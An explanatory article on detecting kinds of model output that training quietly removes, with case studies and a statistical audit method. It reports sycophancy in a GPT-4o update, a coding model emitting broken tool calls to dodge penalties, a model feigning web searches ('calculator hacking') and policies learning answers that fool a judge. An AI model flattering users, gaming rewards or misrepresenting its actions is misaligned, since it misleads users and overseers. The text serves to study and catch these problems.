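In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines reward signals from several sources, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the result.

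The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

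Changes that look safe separately can fail together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and each of two changes shifts the total by 0.12 towards flattery. The honest answer leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 with both. At a β of 0.05, the best policy reduces the odds of flattery to a fifth of their original value with one change, but more than doubles them with both.

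OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. These tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so they were not an independent check on it. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training reward and the test result go up.

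Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account of the weights is plausible, but the post reports no runs that leave out one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

### Fewer edits in a coding model

A reward can also make a useful kind of output rarer when other outputs escape the penalty for failure. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from live use. According to Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, the company originally discarded training examples with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

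If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call brings no penalty. Discarding the example doesn't directly reinforce the broken call either. But training makes failed attempts less likely, and some of their probability can shift to the unpenalized broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

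Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made, and at one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Daily Dose of Data Science's *RL course part 13* reports that Composer's editing rate fell and that Cursor changed the reward to correct this. Some of the missing edits may have been bad, since asking a question is sometimes better. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who lost data after the model wrote a spreadsheet macro without asking what an ambiguous request meant. Judging the change in Composer's behavior would require knowing how many of the missing edits would have been correct.

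### Why missing outputs seldom become incidents

Users are more likely to report a new behavior than a missing one, because a new one is easier to notice. Suppose an odd word that almost never appeared starts appearing in 2% of answers. A user who reads 50 answers has a 64% chance of seeing it. If a useful style of answer instead drops from 2% to zero, the same user sees no examples, but had a 36% chance of seeing none even before the change. Even a user who notices that the style is gone has little reason to attribute the loss to training.

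Developers can search conversations for problems without waiting for complaints. Sheahan used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The search also found problems that users seemed not to have noticed. But because it starts from the user's reaction, it may miss a narrowing of outputs. For example, a user who receives a correct answer as a fraction is unlikely to be upset that the model no longer writes decimals.

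In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, then used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit detected "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

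An audit of GPT-5.4's conversations after release found no new type of misbehaviour, although mentions of goblins rose sharply with that model. The audit checked for deception and other misaligned conduct, which do not include goblin metaphors. It would be just as likely to miss the loss of a dialect or a solution method, because each remaining answer could be acceptable.

Published cases therefore can't show how often training removes good kinds of output, or whether this happens less often than reward hacking. They probably overrepresent problems that users found striking and that companies could explain. The fall in Composer's edits was easier to detect than most losses because a program can count edits. If a developer doesn't track story openings or solution methods, its model could stop producing one of them without anyone complaining.

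## How to compare a model class by class before and after training

Users rarely notice when a kind of answer has gone missing, so a developer has to count each kind before and after training. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, discuss evaluations that report performance separately for different groups of people. They point out that the idea is simple but some design choices affect the results, so evaluators should document them. Some design choices also affect the results when developers compare classes of prompts and outputs, so they should document those too.

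An average can hide large losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority answers. Pooled over three models, the models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

### The steps of an audit

1. Before looking at any results, write down the task classes, the output classes, the smallest loss worth detecting and the statistical test.
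2. Collect prompts for every task class, with extra prompts for rare classes.
3. Sample several answers to each prompt from the checkpoint before training and the checkpoint after it, using the same decoding settings and length limit.
4. Sample the earlier checkpoint a second time to see how much the results vary when the model has not changed.
5. Label the output class of each answer without using the training scorer and without knowing which checkpoint wrote the answer.
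6. Grade each answer with an independent scorer, and count cut-off answers and missing verdicts separately from wrong answers.
7. For every class, report the share, accuracy and pass@k at both checkpoints, with an interval for each change.
8. Use control runs to investigate the cause of any loss.

Using the same decoding settings before and after training makes it possible to attribute a difference in outputs to the training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model. Users may run each model at its own recommended setting, so a second comparison at those settings is useful.

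Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the model then always picks its most likely token. But Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. If the probability of the right answer to a one-token question falls from 55% to 45%, the score on that question at temperature zero falls from 1 to 0. An output class that makes up 10% of sampled outputs may never appear at temperature zero, even if the model hasn't changed.

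The audit should also cover every mode that users can choose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved the same as a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded 75%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share increased. An audit run only in the default mode, with reasoning on, would have missed most of this change.

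To estimate pass@k, the auditor draws $n$ answers to a prompt, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ for a prompt is the probability that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ sampled include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.77. The auditor then averages the estimates over the prompts in each class.

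### A worked example

Suppose an audit has 1,000 prompts in three task classes and, for simplicity, each checkpoint answers each prompt once. A prompt is lost if the answer was right before training and wrong afterwards, and gained if the reverse happened. All the counts in this example are invented.

| Class | Prompts | Correct before | Correct after | Lost | Gained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
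| A | 800 | 480 (60%) | 600 (75%) | 60 | 180 | +15 |
| B | 150 | 75 (50%) | 78 (52%) | 20 | 23 | +2 |
| C | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 14 | 4 | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | 585 (58.5%) | 698 (69.8%) | 94 | 207 | +11.3 |

Overall accuracy rises by 11.3 points while accuracy on class C falls by 20 points. Class C has little effect on the overall figure because it contains only 5% of the prompts.

Researchers who study model updates call a lost prompt a negative flip, and they define the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the number of all prompts, which gives 28% for class C. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of prompts the old model got right, which gives 47% for the same class. A report should state which denominator it uses.

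Negative flips are common in real updates. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models on the HumanEval programming problems. The old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. According to *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), even the slightest changes to training cause such losses in text classifiers. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains, so a class with almost no net change, such as B, can still contain many losses.

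### Testing the loss in class C

The exact McNemar test looks only at prompts whose result changed. If training had no effect on accuracy in class C, each of its 18 changed prompts would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The probability of at least 14 losses would then be the probability of at least 14 heads in 18 coin tosses:

$$\frac{3060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1}{2^{18}} \approx 0.0154.$$

Doubling this, to allow for an equally large imbalance in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.031. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the audit tested three classes. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time.

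The Holm correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Class A passes, with a p-value far below 0.001. Class C is next and fails, because its p-value of 0.031 is above 0.025. The procedure therefore stops before class B, which has a p-value of about 0.76.

This result doesn't show that class C is unharmed. The best estimate is still a loss of 20 points, and the uncertainty around it is large. Let $b$ be the number of lost prompts, $g$ the number gained and $n$ the number in the class. Miller's formula for paired differences then gives a standard error of

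$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\left[\frac{b+g}{n} - \left(\frac{b-g}{n}\right)^2\right]},$$

which is 8.1 points for class C. The approximate 95% interval, before any correction for testing three classes, runs from a loss of 36 points to a loss of 4. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 30 out of 50 with 20 out of 50 would give a larger standard error of about 10 points. Pairing helps because both checkpoints tend to find the same prompts easy or hard.

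The result also depends on choices the auditor should make in advance. A common large-sample version of the McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.018 for the same counts, which would remain significant after the Holm correction. The exact test's result would also have been significant if the developer had named class C beforehand as the only class of concern. Choosing either option after seeing the counts would defeat the purpose of the correction. Class C probably got worse, so the developer shouldn't ignore the loss even though the evidence falls short of the standard set for the audit.

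### Choosing a larger sample

The next step is to test more class C prompts. Suppose a fraction $f$ of prompts will change in either direction, and the smallest net loss worth detecting is $d$. The number needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{f} + z_\beta\sqrt{f-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

For an 80% chance of detection at the strictest Holm threshold for three classes, $z_\alpha$ is 2.39 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The table keeps $f$ at 36%, the rate observed in class C. The exact test needs slightly more prompts than the table lists.

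| Smallest loss to detect | Prompts needed in the class |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 92 |
| 10 points | 375 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 |

With 50 prompts, the original audit had less than an even chance of detecting a true loss of 20 points at that threshold. Its estimate of the loss may also be too large, because chance often contributes to a drop big enough to attract attention. It is therefore safer to plan for the smallest loss that would matter to users than for the loss already observed. The new prompts should be tested separately, because adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below the threshold would raise the false alarm rate.

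If class C makes up 5% of ordinary prompts, a random sample would need 7,500 prompts to include 375 from the class. A smaller sample is enough if it includes extra prompts from class C and the overall accuracy is calculated with each class weighted by its normal share.

Drawing more answers to the same prompts also helps, up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Drawing two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and drawing four reduces it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. With several answers per prompt, the auditor can calculate the change in each prompt's success rate and apply the paired formula to those changes. *evalci* (2026) describes software that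 makes such comparisons using decades-old statistical methods.

Closely related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller measured this on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. Treating each question and its translations as one cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so an audit built this way would need about 3.5 times as many prompts to match the precision of independent ones. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

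### Changes that happen without training

A model's answer to a prompt can change from right to wrong even when the model stays the same. If a model solves each of 50 prompts half of the time, two samples from the same checkpoint will differ on about 25 prompts, and about 12 or 13 of those will look like losses. The 14 losses in class C therefore don't show that the model lost 14 abilities. Evidence of a real change comes from the imbalance between losses and gains.

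On multiple-choice tests, some of the apparent losses come from guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate that number and subtract it. With $m$ options per question, and accuracy $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, the expected share of questions lost through guessing is

$$\frac{1-a}{m-1}\,(1-a').$$

A model that guesses on every two-option question appears to lose 25% of the questions between two tests, and the formula gives exactly that figure. But the formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, so it doesn't account for questions that a model usually, but not always, gets right.

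Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with their starting checkpoints on nearly 100 subdomains. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a base model to follow requests) caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more in culture and general knowledge. It also improved performance in mathematics. Some measured losses may have been changes in format. For example, a model specialised in code could answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract.

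The second sample from the earlier checkpoint measures the variation that a formula for guessing leaves out. Kaplan calls comparing two samples from the same checkpoint a null test, because the average difference should be zero. Most of the noise in his tests came from variation in the models' answers, not from the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. He also trained models on known amounts of harmful advice to see how small a shift the audit could detect. An auditor studying formats could likewise train a copy of a model until its share of decimals falls from 10% to 5%, then check whether the audit detects the fall.

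### When a class seems to have vanished

If the later checkpoint produces no decimals in a sample, its true share of decimals may still be above zero. For a class with share $p$, the probability of seeing no examples in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a class never appears in $n$ answers, its true share could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. With no decimals in 100 answers, the true share of decimals could be up to about 3%, and with none in 1,000, up to 0.3%. If decimals made up 2% of answers before training, finding none in 100 answers afterward isn't enough to conclude that they have become rarer, because an unchanged model would produce none in 13% of such samples. Bringing the limit below 2% takes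 at least 149 answers with no decimals.

For very small samples, the exact formula is better than 3/n. One of Zhang's checks on leaky tests covered only four programs that had passed, and none was a false positive. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the share of false positives extends to 60%.

The limit also depends on which prompts the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Suppose that 16 answers to each of 20 prompts contain no decimals. For those 20 prompts, the limit on the average share of answers with decimals is about 3/320, or 0.9%. For the whole population of prompts, the limit could be as high as 3/20, or 15%, because decimals may occur mainly on a few kinds of prompt that the sample missed. Sampling new prompts would therefore reveal more than drawing further answers to the same 20.

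A developer with access to token probabilities can also check a rare class without sampling it, by taking decimal answers written by the earlier checkpoint and calculating their probability under both checkpoints. Sheng and Lu use the average change per token, which they call likelihood drift, to predict negative flips. If the average log-probability falls by 0.05 per token in a 200-token answer, that exact answer has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely. The model may still give decimals in different words, so the developer should compare the drift with that of fraction answers and also ask the model directly for decimals.

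### Separating changes in share from changes in accuracy

In the worked example, the same prompts are used at both checkpoints, so the task classes keep their shares. The overall gain is then the sum of each class's change multiplied by its share:

$$0.80 \times 15 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 12.0 + 0.3 - 1.0 = 11.3.$$

Output classes are different because training can change how often the model uses each one. Let $s_i$ and $a_i$ be the share and accuracy of output class $i$ before training, and $s_i'$ and $a_i'$ the same quantities afterwards. The change in overall accuracy is exactly

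$$\sum_i (s_i'-s_i)\,\frac{a_i+a_i'}{2} \;+\; \sum_i \frac{s_i+s_i'}{2}\,(a_i'-a_i).$$

The left sum is the part due to changes in share, and the right sum is the part due to changes in accuracy within classes. Suppose a model writes only fractions and decimals.

| | Share before | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 60% | 80% | 90% | 78% |
| Decimals | 40% | 50% | 10% | 45% |

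Overall accuracy rises from 68.0% to 74.7% even though the model has become less accurate in both formats. The shift towards fractions adds 9.45 points, and the lower accuracy within the formats subtracts 2.75. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the model had become better at mathematics.

A user who needs a correct decimal is worse off after training. If the rates are the same on every prompt, the probability that eight answers include at least one correct decimal falls from 83% to 31%. This version of pass@k counts an answer only if it is both correct and in the chosen class. The probability drops sharply because both the share of decimals and their accuracy have fallen.

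The split describes the change but doesn't explain its cause. The earlier checkpoint may have used decimals mainly on hard prompts, which would partly explain why decimals were less accurate. Calculating the split for each prompt and then averaging reduces this problem. If a class has vanished, its new accuracy is undefined, and the auditor has to explicitly ask the model to use that class to find out whether it still can do so correctly.

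### Control runs

To find out whether the scorer caused a loss of decimals, a developer can use two of the training runs suggested earlier for released models. One repeats the reinforcement learning with a repaired scorer and the same prompts, random seeds, settings and number of steps, as Zhang did with the unit tests. The other fine-tunes the starting model on its own correct answers to the same prompts, selected with the repaired scorer.

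| Original scorer | Repaired scorer | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals vanish | Decimals remain | Decimals remain | The scorer's errors |
| Decimals vanish | Decimals vanish | Decimals remain | Reinforcement learning favours common or slightly higher-scoring answers |
| Decimals vanish | Decimals vanish | Decimals vanish | Something the runs share, such as the prompts |

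Real results will usually be less clear-cut, with decimals declining by different amounts in each run. The developer should again compare the runs at equal accuracy.

The source of the fine-tuning examples matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. But fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the base model on the new task, measured by KL divergence, not on the algorithm. A control trained on the final policy's outputs would therefore probably lose decimals too. If the control were trained on a teacher model's answers instead, any difference could come from the teacher's style.

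A run with random rewards shows how much of the change doesn't depend on what the scorer measures. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A developer who tested only the correct rewards might have credited them with the entire gain. If decimals decline just as much under random rewards as under the real scorer, how the scorer rates them can't be the main reason.

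Intermediate checkpoints can help show why decimals lost share, because the timing of the decline should depend on the cause. If the scorer is correct and fractions gain share only because they are more common, decimals should decline while the model still makes errors and level off as the errors disappear. If the scorer rejects many correct decimals, the decline should continue even after the model answers every question correctly, because those rejections still produce a training signal. The auditor can plot the share of decimals alongside independently measured accuracy to see which pattern occurs.

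Errors in the training code are another possible cause. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in the GRPO code of TRL, a widely used training library, that replaced a ratio meant for each token with an average over the whole sequence. The training loss still decreased normally, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with the published specification for DeepSeek-V3. Such a bug would affect both reinforcement learning runs in the table but not the fine-tuning run, so the results could match the second row even if the bug were the cause. Repeating one of the reinforcement learning runs with a different implementation can help check for this.

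The number of runs limits what an audit can show about a training method. A thousand prompts can give a precise comparison of two checkpoints, but another run with a different seed might keep the decimals. Zhang trained five seeds per condition. Even if all five differences point the same way, an exact sign-flip test can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/2⁵, or 0.031. Passing the strictest Holm threshold for three classes would take at least six seeds, however many prompts each run is tested on.

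### Classes chosen after the fact

An auditor who checks many classes will usually find one that seems to have got worse. If 20 classes are independent and none has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Correcting for 20 tests solves the problem only if the auditor reports all 20.

Zhang's finding about leaky held-out problems shows how much the choice of boundary between classes can matter. Zhang chose the boundary between leaky and clean problems after seeing the data, and so repeated the test with 106 different specifications. The original specification ranked 43rd by strength of test statistic. Adjusted p-values ranged from 0.091 to 0.393, depending on the adjustment method, and Zhang notes that these don't account for every choice in the analysis.

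Harmon and colleagues combined their subdomains into nine groups, partly based on similar patterns of forgetting. This makes the results easier to read, but it also makes the differences between groups look clearer than they would if the groups had been fixed in advance.

Kaplan ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overall score didn't move, but two kinds shifted more clearly than the rest. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results on the new questions. An auditor can do the same by using one set of prompts to look for damaged classes and another to confirm the damage.

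### Wrong class labels

Even a fairly accurate labeller can hide a loss in a rare class. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of the class C prompts in the worked example but also puts 5% of the other prompts in class C. The group it labels class C then contains 45 real class C prompts and about 47 others. The model's accuracy falls by 20 points on the real ones but rises by about 13 on the others, so the measured loss is only about 3 points. Adding more prompts would reduce the random error in this figure but would not remove the bias caused by mislabelling.

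For output classes, the labeller's error rate can also change during training. An audit that used the language detector from the arithmetic experiments would have reported a loss of English in OLMo3, even though the model was still writing in English. People should therefore check a sample of labels from each class at both checkpoints.

### A scorer shared with training

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect a change, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after. This is correct when the error rates stay constant. If true accuracy is $a$, the judge accepts a share $\mathrm{FPR} + J a$ of the answers, so the measured change is the true change in accuracy multiplied by $J$, which makes it smaller but keeps its sign. Kaplan adds that the method fails if the judge can't detect any part of the change.

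Training against the same judge makes this kind of failure much more likely. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy's true accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. If those error rates stay constant, measured accuracy falls from 59% to 50%. But if the policy has also learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 35% of the time, measured accuracy rises from 59% to 65%.

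Using several other judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine judges together were worth about two independent votes. A grader based on a different kind of evidence, such as running a program or asking an expert, is more likely to reveal an error that the judges share.

Evaluating two control runs with a scorer that only one of them trained on can inflate that run's score. Zhang graded held-out programs with the same kind of extra tests that one group of policies had trained on. This would tend to help that group, which makes the tiny overall gap between the groups more convincing and the larger gap on leaky problems less so.

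### Prompts that leave out rare users

An audit can't detect damage to a class that its prompts don't include. If a group of users sends one in every 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none from that group. Collecting 375 of the group's prompts by random sampling would take about 375,000 prompts.

A larger sample of usage logs may still miss people the model serves badly, because they may have stopped using it. Prompts that others write for them can also be unrepresentative, as the machine-translated texts in the dialect audit may have been. The best remedy is to ask speakers of the dialect, or users with the relevant needs, to write prompts and judge the answers. If that isn't possible, the developer should list the group as untested, since a good overall score is no evidence about it.
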